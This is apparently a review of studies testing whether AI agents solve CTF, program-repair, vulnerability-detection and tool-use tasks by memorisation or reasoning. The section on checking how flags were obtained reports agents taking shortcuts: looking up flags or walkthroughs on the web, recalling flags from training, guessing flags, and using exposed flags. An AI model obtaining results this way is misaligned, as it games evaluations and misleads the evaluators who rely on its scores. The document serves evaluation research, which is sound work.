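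Of the failed runs, 97.9% ended at the token limit, 1.1% ended because the agent submitted three wrong flags, and the rest ended at a message limit. Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the changes made the agents work harder but did not usually lead them to a wrong answer.

The token limit caused at least 85% of the failures on versions without obfuscation, even if every failure with another cause was on one of those versions. The overall figure might not have reflected these versions well, because about 85% of all failures were on obfuscated ones.

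The agents' commands also suggest that the insertions added work. Over 1,040 runs, the agents made 4,440 tool calls on the original programs, 4,535 on the renamed ones and 8,776 on those with all four insertions. Much of the increase came from `grep`, which searches text for a pattern, and `sed`, which can print selected lines, as the agents looked for the relevant code in a more complicated program.

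In two attempts at an obfuscated Cybench challenge, the DeepSeek model recognised that the program was compressed and wrote a script to decompress it. One script worked, and the model solved the challenge. The other contained a syntax error, and by the time the model had a working script, it had used too much of its budget to finish. The failure had more to do with this error than with whether the model remembered the challenge.

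A larger token budget would show how many failures came from the limit, but not how the agents solved the originals, because all 24 versions have the same solution strategy. One InterCode-CTF challenge requires the agent to replace a call that executes hidden text with one that prints it. An agent that remembers this step from a write-up can use it on any version once it has found the right line. High success after renaming could therefore come from template recall or transferable reasoning.

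The flag also stays the same, so an agent that had memorised it could submit it for every version without reading the program. The low success rate on obfuscated programs suggests that agents seldom did this, but the experiment cannot rule out that some had memorised the flag and needed to see the familiar code to recall it.

The researchers chose challenges that models could already solve, so the 98.0% success rate on the originals was expected and does not measure ability on CTFs in general. The choice was sensible, because a change cannot lower a success rate that is already near zero, but it means the drops in success rate apply only to easy challenges. A useful control would be to apply the same changes to equally easy challenges written after the models' training cutoffs. A similar drop on those would be due to added difficulty, while a larger drop on the public challenges would be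 evidence of memorisation.

### More reasoning effort

Honarvar and colleagues report that the high reasoning setting made little difference. They scored each configuration by its chance of outperforming another, randomly chosen configuration on the same version of a challenge, counting a tie as half. With more reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60.4% to 56.1% and GPT-5.1's rose from 46.4% to 52.4%, while Kimi K2's and Qwen 3 Max's changed by about a point or less. The changes nearly cancel on average, but those for Gemini and GPT-5.1 are too large to dismiss as noise.

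This does not show that the agents relied on memory. The default setting still allowed some reasoning, and an agent can also reason by running a command and studying the result. Longer reasoning may have used up tokens that the agent needed for tool calls. Agents also solved most versions either nearly always or, because of the obfuscation, very rarely, which left little room for improvement.

### Repairing older and newer bugs

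*A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of real Java bugs. A model is more likely to have memorised Defects4J, which contains 854 older, widely published bugs, than GitBug-Java, which contains 199 from January to October 2023. The model received a faulty function and a failing test, and had to write a version of the function that passed all the project's tests.

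The researchers replaced names with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, nested conditions differently and swapped the sides of comparisons. Unlike the insertions in Evolve-CTF, these edits hardly lengthen a program, so longer input is a less likely cause of failure. The researchers prompted each model ten times per version and counted a prompt as successful if at least one of the suggested repairs passed the tests. The table gives average success rates in per cent for the three models tested on both collections.

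| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 72.4 | 68.1 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 61.9 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.2 | 51.4 | 55.3 | 46.7 |

The results for Claude and GPT-4o are what one would expect if memory had helped with the older bugs. GPT-4o mini does not fit this pattern, because it lost more on the newer ones. But the GitBug-Java averages cover only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o mini, too few to measure a difference of a few points. The models could also have seen the newer bugs, since their training ended in October or November 2023, according to the study.

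The way the researchers selected bugs also exaggerates the drops. They included only bugs that a model had repaired at least once in their original form. Suppose that a model has a 5% chance of repairing a bug on each prompt, whether the bug is original or rewritten. It will succeed at least once in ten prompts on about 40% of the original bugs, and its average success rate on those will be 12.5%. Its success rate on the rewritten versions will be 5%, so the edits will appear to lower the rate by 7.5 percentage points even though they have no effect.

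This selection effect matters most for weak models. On Defects4J, StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, and selection alone could explain the drop. It explains much less of the drop for a model such as Claude, which repaired most of its selected bugs repeatedly. Including every bug that a model repaired in either version would treat the two versions equally.

For the four open models, De Koning and colleagues also measured how predictable each original file was to the model, as membership tests do. The drop was largest for the fifth of bugs whose files were most predictable. Within the more predictable half, the correlation between predictability and the size of the drop ranged from 0.17 to 0.40, depending on the model. This is some evidence that memorisation contributed, but conventional code is also predictable to a model that has never seen it. For three of the four models, the drop was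 also larger in the least predictable files, where memorisation is an unlikely cause.

As in Evolve-CTF, renaming did little harm by itself but more when combined with structural changes, although one model, Gemma 2, was sensitive to renaming alone. Some bugs showed much larger effects than the average. For example, Claude repaired one bug in all ten attempts before rewriting and in none of the ten after.

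### Judging whether code is safe

In vulnerability detection, a model reads source code and judges whether it contains a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A harmless edit should leave the verdict unchanged, while a security fix should change it, even if the fix alters only one line. Evaluators need both kinds of edit, as the verdicts of two imaginary detectors illustrate:

| Version of a function | Correct verdict | Detector that flags everything | Detector that looks for certain names |
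|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Vulnerable, renamed | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| Fixed | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Fixed, renamed | safe | unsafe | safe |

The first detector always gives the same verdict after renaming, but it never recognises a fix. The second gives a different verdict after renaming, although the weakness has not changed. A third detector that had memorised the published function and its fix could judge both correctly under their original names but fail on the renamed copies.

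Early detectors did badly on such tests. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), Risse and Böhme found that leading models relied on features unrelated to the vulnerability and could not distinguish vulnerable functions from their fixed versions. PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, introduced scoring by pairs, and the models tested on it rarely judged both functions in a pair correctly. SecLLMHolmes, another 2024 benchmark, found that models' verdicts varied between runs and could change after minor edits to the code.

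In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined how training affects these failures. They trained five models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters on vulnerable functions mixed with unrelated safe ones. On a test of the same kind, the models reached F1 scores, which balance false alarms against missed vulnerabilities, of 78% to 84%. But when the safe functions were fixed versions of the vulnerable ones, the models flagged 94% to 95% of the fixed versions as vulnerable.

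Their F1 on this second test was still about 72% to 73%, but a detector that flagged every function would have scored about the same, because slightly more than half of the functions were vulnerable. A detector can therefore reach this F1 even if it recognises almost no fixes.

Huang and colleagues also made seven kinds of harmless edit, including random names, unreachable code and extra spaces. Models trained only on verdicts lost 3.9 to 7.2 F1 points. Models that also learned to write explanations lost at most about 1.1 points, and some improved slightly. However, when the researchers trained and tested these models on vulnerable functions and their fixes, accuracy was only 52% to 54%. A detector that performs close to chance has little accuracy to lose, so the models' stability is weak evidence of understanding.

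A model can also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) required models to identify the cause of a vulnerability, and used GPT-5 to compare each explanation with a reference. On 114 real vulnerabilities and their fixes, ten models gave a wrong explanation for 30.3% of their correct verdicts. Even the strongest models, such as Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, correctly handled both a vulnerability and its fix less than 30% of the time.

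To test harmless edits, Lu and colleagues used 100 small programs from the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of deliberately faulty code. They applied 26 kinds of transformation, including renaming and inserting unused code, but left the lines that caused the weakness unchanged. They then checked that each program still compiled and reviewed it by hand. With a basic prompt, the average F1 for identifying the correct cause fell from 53.5% to 26.8% after the edits. When the prompt also named the type of weakness to look for, the score fell from 62.0% to 47.5%.

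Naming the weakness in the prompt made a large difference for some models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69.1% to 22.9% with the basic prompt, but only from 96.0% to 80.0% when the prompt named the weakness. It could evidently still recognise most of the weaknesses after the edits. With the basic prompt, it may have reported something suspicious in the added code instead, which would count as the wrong cause.

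Added code can distract a model that is reasoning as well as one that is matching patterns, so Lu and colleagues go too far in attributing any drop to reliance on irrelevant features of the code. Models may also have seen the Juliet programs in training, so part of the drop could arise because the rewritten programs no longer match what the models memorised. The published percentages imply 50 vulnerable programs in the original set and 52 in the rewritten one, a difference too small to explain a fall of 27 points.

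Harmless edits do not always lower scores. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026) cites research in which obfuscation sometimes improved detection, depending on which surface cues it altered. In *LLMxCPG* (2025), edits to PrimeVul code made a detector miss fewer vulnerabilities but raised the proportion of false alarms among its warnings. If rewriting corrects ten wrong verdicts and makes ten correct ones wrong, the average score stays the same and the variant gap is zero, even though 20 verdicts changed. An evaluator should therefore count the changes in each direction as well as the difference in averages.

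Evaluations also have to measure accuracy and robustness separately. *SoK* (2025) compared six large language models with a smaller specialised one and found little correlation between accuracy on unedited code and robustness to superficial edits.

Newer models are much better at finding vulnerabilities in rewritten code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tested three models on vulnerable code that earlier researchers had transformed to evade either conventional analysis tools or GPT-4. GPT-4 did poorly, but GPT-5 mini identified more than 94% of the vulnerabilities without a hint. When the prompt named the vulnerability and asked whether it was present, GPT-5 mini scored close to 100% and GPT-5.4 more than 99%. A model that always answered "yes" would also do well here, because the code was vulnerable. Repeating the test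 on copies with the vulnerabilities fixed, transformed in the same way, would show how often the models raise false alarms.

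## Changing the commands or the rules

A semantics-preserving transformation leaves the old solution valid, so a solver that remembers it can still pass. A tester can instead change the commands, or the rules they follow, so that the remembered solution fails.

### Counterfactual tasks and comprehension checks

The method comes from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which treats a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input *x* into an answer *y* under a set of conditions *w*, called a world. The default world has the conditions that most text assumes, such as counting in base 10. A counterfactual world changes a condition but keeps the general procedure. In base 9, for example, people still add column by column but carry at nine instead of ten. The sum of 35 and 26 is 61 in base 10 and 62 in base 9, so a solver that answers 61 to the base-9 question has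 probably used the default rule.

A model that fails under changed rules might have misunderstood the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore add a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the original and changed rules. For addition in base 9, they ask which number comes after 38, which is 40 in base 9 but 39 in base 10. A model that passes the check but fails the addition understands the change but cannot apply it reliably.

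"Reasoning or Reciting?" tested four models on 11 tasks. GPT-4, working step by step, added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 but only 38.6% in base 9, although it passed 90.0% of the checks that it understood base 9. The paper also tested a made-up version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of 73.5% of programs under the normal rule and 24.8% under the new one, although it passed 90.9% of the checks that it understood the new rule. Misunderstanding the changed rules can therefore explain only a small part of either gap.

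GPT-4's accuracy followed the familiarity of a base better than its difficulty. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 far more than base 9. Base 9 could be harder because its numbers are slightly longer, but numbers are longer still in base 8, where GPT-4 got 60.2% right. It got 74.0% right in base 16, which needs six extra digit symbols. Its accuracy was also well above zero in every base. Wu and colleagues conclude that recall and reasoning coexist in a model.

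The GPT-4 they tested dates from March 2023, and newer models handle some changes of this kind perfectly and others badly. In a 2026 test, three models learned meaningless command names without failing any run. But all three agents that Nishizaka and colleagues tested failed on the scrambled WebAssembly instruction codes. Neither test repeated the arithmetic, so they don't show how far that gap has closed.

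### Two changed versions of `find`

For the renamed `find` command, the tester supplies a manual for `seek`. A comprehension problem is easier to detect if this manual includes an option that a careless reader might choose by mistake. Suppose that `-age` counts the days since a file's contents changed, and `-rest` counts the days since anybody read the file. The request is unchanged, so the correct command is still `seek . -kind f -bulk +10M -age -1`. Different wrong answers then have different likely causes:

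| Wrong answer | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| `find . -type f -size +10M -mtime -1` | Habit: the solver did not use the manual |
| `seek . -type f -size +10M -mtime -1` | Habit in part: the solver took only the tool's name from the manual |
| `seek . -kind f -bulk +10M -rest -1` | Misreading: the usual command would not lead a solver to `-rest` |

For the version with reversed signs, the tester can choose files that make each mistake visible in the output. Suppose the directory holds a large file (40 MB) and a small file (2 MB) that changed two hours ago, and two more of the same sizes that changed five days ago. The manual again swaps the meanings of `+n` and `-n`.

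| Conditions in the command | File returned | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| `-size -10M -mtime +1` | large, recent | Correct use of the new rule |
| `-size +10M -mtime -1` | small, old | Habit, or a failure to understand the rule |
| `-size -10M -mtime -1` | large, old | The solver applied the rule only to size |
| `-size +10M -mtime +1` | small, recent | The solver applied the rule only to time |

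The second row is ambiguous, because a solver that misread the manual would write the same command as one that fell back on habit. To separate the two, the tester can start a fresh conversation with the same manual and ask whether `-size +10M` matches a 2 MB file, and whether `-mtime -1` matches a file that changed five days ago. Under that manual, the correct answer to both is yes. A solver that answers both correctly but still writes the usual command has probably fallen back on habit. If it answers no, it has either misread the manual or treated it as wrong. The tester can make the latter less likely by stating that the manual accurately describes the installed tool.

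The check has to be run in a separate conversation because its questions would otherwise remind the solver of the new rule. The solver also has to give its first command without running anything, so that it can't succeed by trial and error.

### ScrambleToolBench

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, August 2026) removes the manual as well as the familiar names. It simulates a terminal with 28 tools for work such as listing directories, testing network connections and showing scheduled jobs. Each run gives the tools random names such as `fn_3d8a` and disguises their argument names, output labels and words for success and failure. An agent has to find out what a tool does by calling it. If the agent supplies the wrong arguments, the error message lists the right ones. Only the commands for submitting an answer, skipping a task and ending the run keep their plain names.

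A run has five tasks in system administration, diagnostics or security, and the agent can take up to 100 actions on each. Some tools are useful in several tasks, so an agent that remembers what it has learned will need fewer actions later. Toh and colleagues first used the normal names as a control, then the scrambled names. They also added three complications to the scrambled version:

- **Drift:** between tasks, seven of the 28 names move to different tools.
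- **Failures:** a valid call has a 15% chance of returning a timeout instead of a result.
- **Time windows:** in some tasks, the agent must finish within ten actions of calling a certain command.

The table gives the percentage of 20 runs in which a model solved all five tasks. The eight models left out of the table solved at most 5% of the scrambled runs but are included in the average.

| Model | Normal names | Scrambled | With drift | With failures | With time windows | All three |
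|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 90 | 85 | 65 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60 | 35 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6, 27 billion parameters | 95 | 55 | 25 | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Average of all 15 models | 93 | 32 | 23 | 26 | 19 | 3 |

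The control shows that the tasks are easy for these models when the names are familiar. Scores for scrambled names vary widely around the average, with three models at 100%, three between 45% and 60%, and nine at 10% or below. With only 20 runs, differences of one or two runs mean little, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of 83%.

Some of the low scores come from agents giving up early. In every run it failed, GPT-5.4 stopped before reaching the action limit, having solved about two of the five scrambled tasks on average. These runs don't show whether it could have worked out the remaining tools if it had kept exploring.

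The best models clearly learned during the run. With scrambled names and no drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro took about 42 actions on the first task and fewer than six on the fifth, where five is the minimum. It can't have memorised the names in training, because each run generates new ones. But the tools do ordinary jobs, so once an agent recognises the one that lists files, it can use the new name in a familiar procedure. Success on the scrambled tasks therefore rules out recall of complete command lines, but not template recall.

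### Finding a command that has moved

Drift makes a known name run the wrong tool. An agent that has kept notes can find the tool it needs without trying every name, because the names have only changed places. Suppose that A lists files, B tests a connection and C shows a variable. After the drift, listing has moved to B, the connection test to C and the variable to A. The agent wants to list files:

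1. It calls A and gets a variable. According to its notes, the variable used to be at C.
2. It calls C and gets a connection test, which used to be at B.
3. It calls B and gets the list of files.

Toh and colleagues call this cycle tracing. In the benchmark, the seven names that move form one cycle, so an agent needs at most six extra calls to find a tool. Each task uses four tools. If the names that move are chosen at random, the expected number of extra calls per task is

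(1 − C(21, 4)/C(28, 4)) × 6 ≈ 4.25,

where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* items from *n*. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one of the four tools has moved, which is about 71%. Finding a single tool by trying names at random would take 14 extra calls on average.

Neither of the two models that Toh and colleagues examined was nearly as efficient as cycle tracing. On tasks two to five, Gemini 3.1 Pro used 23.7 more actions than the minimum and Claude Sonnet 5 used 31.9 more, which is 5.6 and 7.5 times the number expected with cycle tracing. These ratios are somewhat unfair to the models, because cycle tracing needs complete notes, and by the end of the first task the models had successfully used only about 21 or 22 of the 28 tools. Some of the extra actions would have been necessary even without drift. Subtracting the extra actions that the same models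 used on scrambled tasks without drift lowers the ratios to about 4.4 and 4.8.

A more direct measure is how often an agent called the next name in the chain within three actions of discovering a change. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% if it had chosen randomly among the names it knew. Sonnet 5 did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% by chance. Sonnet's rate is probably above chance, but far too low for cycle tracing to have been its usual method.

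### Memory and reasoning effort

Toh and colleagues also gave four models a persistent memory, made up of notes on what each command seemed to do and on the steps that had solved earlier tasks. Every prompt included the notes, and the model could edit them. Average completion rates rose by 8 percentage points with scrambled names alone, by 14 with drift and by 9 with all three complications. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved most in the hardest condition, from completing 4 of 20 runs to completing 10.

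The memory reduced wasted actions. Under drift, Gemini repeated identical calls 24.6 times per run with the memory, down from 38.2 without. But it still followed the chain only 12.8% of the time, compared with 10.9% for random choice, even though the notes made it easy to look up where a tool had been. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with the memory than without, possibly because it failed to correct its notes.

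Toh and colleagues conclude that agents can build a map of the tools but do not use it to deduce where a tool has gone. Instead, they search exhaustively or keep using a name that no longer works. In one run, a Qwen model had learned which command searched for files. After the drift, that command returned empty results, but the model kept calling it with different file patterns. This is a failure to adapt rather than memorisation, because the outdated belief came from earlier in the same run, not from training.

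The paper's claim that more reasoning improves completion only by allowing more exhaustive search is less convincing. Under drift, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 10% of runs at the low reasoning setting and 90% at the high one, while its token use per solved task hardly changed. Sonnet 5 used the most tokens per solved task at the low setting, and with more reasoning it made fewer calls to commands it had already explored. The models searched more efficiently with more reasoning, although they did not discover cycle tracing.

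### Long procedures with familiar parts

*AgentEscapeBench* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the tools recognisable but makes the procedure unfamiliar. Each of its 270 tasks is an escape room in which an agent must use tools that decode text, open archives or calculate checksums. Clues in a story indicate which tools need another tool's output. Some tools and objects appear only after the agent solves an earlier part. The tasks have 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 linked parts, and a program checks the final answer.

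Guo and colleagues tested 16 models, and people attempted the same tasks with the same interface and feedback. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by people and by the three models that attempted the longest tasks.

| Number of parts | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 | 91.7 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 15 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
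| 20 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| 25 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 43.3 | 13.3 |

Guo and colleagues infer that models perform much worse when a task departs from familiar templates. But GPT-5.4 did almost as well as people on the five-part tasks, which are also unfamiliar. The benchmark has no familiar tasks of the same length, so it cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of length.

Length alone could account for Opus's decline. A solver that completes five parts 90% of the time, and is equally reliable on every part, would complete 25 parts about 59% of the time (0.90<sup>5</sup>). Opus solved 60%. The same calculation predicts 85% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for Gemini. Both scored far lower, so they became less reliable on each part as the tasks grew longer. People did too, scoring below the predicted 92%. The comparison at 25 parts uses only 30 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval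 for the difference between people and Opus runs from −3 to 43 points.

The records of the runs suggest that agents lost track of intermediate results. In five-part tasks, 77% to 90% of the values that most models passed to later tools came from the correct earlier outputs. With 20 parts, the rate was 48.0% for Opus and below 20% for the weaker models, which often guessed values or took them from the wrong tool. Agents also called tools before they had the necessary inputs. An agent that falls back on a memorised procedure might make these mistakes, but so might one that reasons correctly about each step but forgets an earlier result.

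ScrambleToolBench and AgentEscapeBench test different abilities. An agent in ScrambleToolBench must discover what the tools do, but the tasks are short once it has. AgentEscapeBench tells the agent what the tools do, and the agent has to work out a long sequence of steps. Neither benchmark requires the agent to obey a written rule that contradicts a habit, as the reversed `find` task does.

### Solutions left in plain sight

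An agent that follows a remembered routine might also miss useful information that the routine does not call for. In April 2026, *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues) tested this by putting the complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, the solution was in a file called `solution.sh` in the agent's working directory. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs such as handling email and calendars, it was available through a command described in the help text as returning the complete solution.

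They counted a solution as seen when it appeared in the agent's output, and as used when the agent issued any command that referred to it, even if the command only read it. The table gives both rates as percentages of all runs.

| Model | Terminal-Bench, seen | Terminal-Bench, used | SWE-bench, seen | SWE-bench, used | AppWorld, seen | AppWorld, used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 | 37.1 | 98.2 | 17.4 | 97.5 | 0.5 |
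| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 | 49.9 | 53.4 | 5.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, with further training on terminal tasks | 79.7 | 50.3 | 93.9 | 14.8 | 90.8 | 6.3 |

The Terminal-Bench prompt already told agents to investigate every file they found. Without that instruction or any other encouragement to explore, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in only 23.1% of runs. None of the three models was among the strongest available in 2026, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

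Engländer and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of "environmental curiosity", meaning that agents look for the information they expect and disregard the rest. Two of their findings support the idea that agents follow a learned routine. Agents given a dedicated file editor in addition to the shell solved more SWE-bench tasks but used the solution less often. Compared with broader training on terminal tasks, further training on AppWorld raised ordinary success on AppWorld from 34.7% to 43.8% but lowered use of the solution from 6.3% to 3.7%.

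An agent might also ignore a solution because it suspects a trap or thinks that using a ready-made answer is cheating. Engländer and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to classify the agents' written reasoning in runs where they saw the solution and did not use it. No runs were classified as showing suspicion, and at most 4.9% as showing that the agent preferred its own approach. On SWE-bench and AppWorld, the reasoning in most of these runs did not mention the solution. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in about half of these runs but still did not use it. Agents may not write down why they ignore something, so this evidence does not rule out a learned reluctance to use answers.

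Inability explains little of the agent's failure to use the file. When instructed to run the solution, gpt-oss-120b did so in 95% of runs and solved 81.7% of the tasks, compared with 55.9% when it only had the file available. Reminding it to consider whether its observations were relevant when it first saw the file raised use from 37.1% to 53.3%. So a good part of the failure seems to occur because the agent does not stop to consider information it has and can apply.

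A remembered routine could cause such inattention, but the experiment does not show that it did. A useful test would compare tasks that resemble the model's training tasks with equally difficult ones that do not. If routines are responsible, agents should ignore the solution more often on the familiar tasks. Replacing the solution with an unexpected but legitimate fact, such as a note that the reversed manual applies to this machine, would also remove any worry about cheating.

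### Load, translation and practice

Unfamiliar names give a model more to read and remember, which could lower its score even if it had never relied on habit. Toh and colleagues ran the original tasks with normal names, which shows that the tasks themselves are easy but does not measure this extra load. To measure it for `find`, a tester could replace the `+` and `-` signs with new symbols, so that `@10M` means more than 10 MB and `%10M` means less, and supply a manual as long as the one for the reversed signs. The model would have to learn just as much, but nothing would contradict what it already knows. If a model solved 90% of tasks with the normal signs, 85% with the new symbols and 55% with the reversed signs, the extra load would explain about 5 points of the drop and conflict with habit would explain most of the other 30.

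A model might also pass by recalling the usual command and replacing each name or sign with its new equivalent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for some of their tasks, including one that swaps words in logic problems. Such translation is still a kind of reasoning, and it works wherever the old and new rules correspond exactly. To find out whether the model can do more than translate, a tester needs a change without that correspondence. In the invented Python, for example, subtracting 1 from every number in square brackets does not turn the code back into ordinary Python, because some of those numbers are dictionary keys instead of positions.

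The equivalent for `find` is a manual that reverses the signs for size but not for time. The correct conditions are `-size -10M -mtime -1`. A solver that flips every sign writes `-size -10M -mtime +1`, and one that answers from habit writes `-size +10M -mtime -1`. The tester can therefore tell whether the solver read the manual correctly, flipped the signs mechanically or answered from habit.

People also slow down and make mistakes when a convention changes, such as when they drive on the other side of the road. Wu and colleagues hypothesise that people could adapt given enough time. Guo and colleagues tested people, but only on unfamiliar tasks, so their results do not show how much a rule change affects a person's performance. A proper control would test experienced administrators on both the usual and the reversed `find` tasks, with the same manual and number of practice examples as the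 model. It would record time as well as errors, because a slow correct answer still shows that the person can apply the new rule.

When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, and the gap with base 10 shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. Much of the original gap therefore came from a lack of practice, which GPT-4 could make up without further training. A tester should run the reversed `find` task before and after giving the model a few examples. A model that makes errors at first and then recovers, as people do, has adapted to the new rule, whereas one that still writes the usual signs after 16 examples has a much stronger habit.

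## Checking how the answer was reached

The trace of a run often shows how the agent obtained the flag. Altered tasks do not show this, but they do show how well the agent's success holds up when the task changes.

### Five ways to get a flag

In November 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre of the US standards agency NIST, published examples of unintended solutions from its Cybench runs. Some agents found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. GPT-5 used flags or walkthroughs from the web to solve challenges three times, and o3 did so once. All 14 models in one sample tried to guess flags by combining words from the challenge description, but none succeeded.

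The trace helps to tell the possible origins of a flag apart, though each has a look-alike:

| Origin of the flag | Typical trace | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Executed solution | The agent attacks the target, and the flag then appears in its output | The agent may have remembered the attack |
| Exposed file | The flag appears in the target's output before any attack | Finding the file may be the intended solution |
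| Web page | The flag first appears in text from an outside site | The page may supply only the method, and the target the flag |
| Memory | The flag first appears in the agent's reasoning, and no output explains it | A lucky guess looks the same |
| Guess | The agent submits likely phrases, often several | A partly remembered flag looks the same |

The order of an agent's steps matters as much as the commands it runs. Suppose an agent prints the readable text in a program at step 4, works out how the program hides its secret at step 9, and decodes the flag at step 10. If the flag first appears at step 10, the agent did the intended work. If the text at step 4 already contained the flag, the later steps were unnecessary.

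### How CTF-ABACUS classifies a flag

CTF-ABACUS, which Milner and colleagues published in August 2026, automates this kind of reading. They applied it to 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, the lightweight benchmark CTFTiny and a set from Hack The Box. All the agents ran in D-CIPHER, which divides the work between a planner and several executors. The procedure has five stages:

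1. **Label each step.** The framework merges the actions of the planner and executors into one sequence. A language model acting as judge then assigns each step to one of five phases of a penetration test (preparation, gathering information, analysing vulnerabilities, exploitation and what follows it) and names the technique.
2. **Find the first real exploitation.** The judge looks for the first step that genuinely exploits the target. It has no reference solution, so it has to infer this from what the agent did.
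3. **Find the flag's first appearance.** A fixed rule locates it and records whether it came from the target, an outside source or the agent's reasoning.
4. **Assign an origin.** A flag that the target reveals after exploitation counts as a genuine solve. If the target reveals it without earlier exploitation, the label is "undemonstrated exploit". A flag from an outside source counts as looked up.
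5. **Send unclear cases to people.** Human reviewers examined all 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning.

Two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately labelled every trace, so that it would be easier to notice if either favoured models from its own family. The main results use the Claude judge's labels.

### The origins of 1,056 flags

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. The counts below follow from the percentages and totals in the paper:

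| Origin | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Derived in reasoning, confirmed by people | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the target | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked from the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

Milner and colleagues call the last four groups, 16.2% of the total, unsupported. The targets exposed 151 of these 171 flags, and models recalled or looked up only 17. Recall therefore raised the scores in this study only a little, and much less than exposure did. An evaluator can repair a challenge that exposes its flag but cannot remove a flag from a model's memory.

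Some of the exposed flags may be legitimate solves. A beginner's challenge may only require finding and reading a file, and Milner and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases even a human reviewer cannot always tell an exploit from a shortcut.

The benchmarks differed considerably. These figures are medians over the six models:

| Benchmark | Runs that recovered the flag | Recovered flags backed by execution | Techniques per run |
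|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% | 5.5 |
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% | 6.5 |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% | 2.5 |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% | 9 |

Unsupported flags made up 8.6% of all recoveries on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench. Cybench, which had the lowest recovery rate, therefore also had the least trustworthy recoveries. Agents used the most techniques on Cybench, so a varied trace is not evidence that the agent solved the task itself.

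The same challenge could also give different kinds of evidence for different models. Among the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, 46.4% had only execution-backed recoveries, 13.3% had none, and 40.3% had a mixture. Only five challenges exposed the flag to all six models. Removing those five would leave most of the problem, so evaluators have to check individual runs as well as challenges.

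### Lower scores and a different ranking

Counting only execution-backed flags lowers every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. The paper gives these reductions as percentages, but they must be percentage points because the strict rule rejects 286 flags, which is 27% of the flags recovered but about 20% of the attempts. The rule also rejects the 115 flags that people accepted as derived, so it measures observed execution and is somewhat harsh as a measure of ability.

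The models' ranking also changed, with a rank correlation of 0.60 between the ordinary and strict scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from −0.06 for Hack The Box to 0.88 for Cybench. With only six models, a difference of a few flags can swap two adjacent models, so the new ranking is not necessarily more reliable than the old one. Milner and colleagues found that the size of the correction depended far more on the benchmark than on the model. Scores fell by an average of 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF.

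### How reliable the labels are

Security researchers judged a sample of 92 flags again without seeing the framework's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of its verdicts of genuine solves and 86.7% of its verdicts of undemonstrated exploits. A 10% sample would contain 77 flags from the first group and 15 from the second, and the percentages fit agreement on 72 and 13 of them. Because the second group is so small, its figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 96%.

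If each disagreement moves a flag from one group to the other, then at the same error rates about 50 of the 770 flags would leave the execution-backed group and about 20 would join it. Its share would fall from 72.9% to about 70%. The overall result is therefore fairly robust, although the label on any single flag may be wrong.

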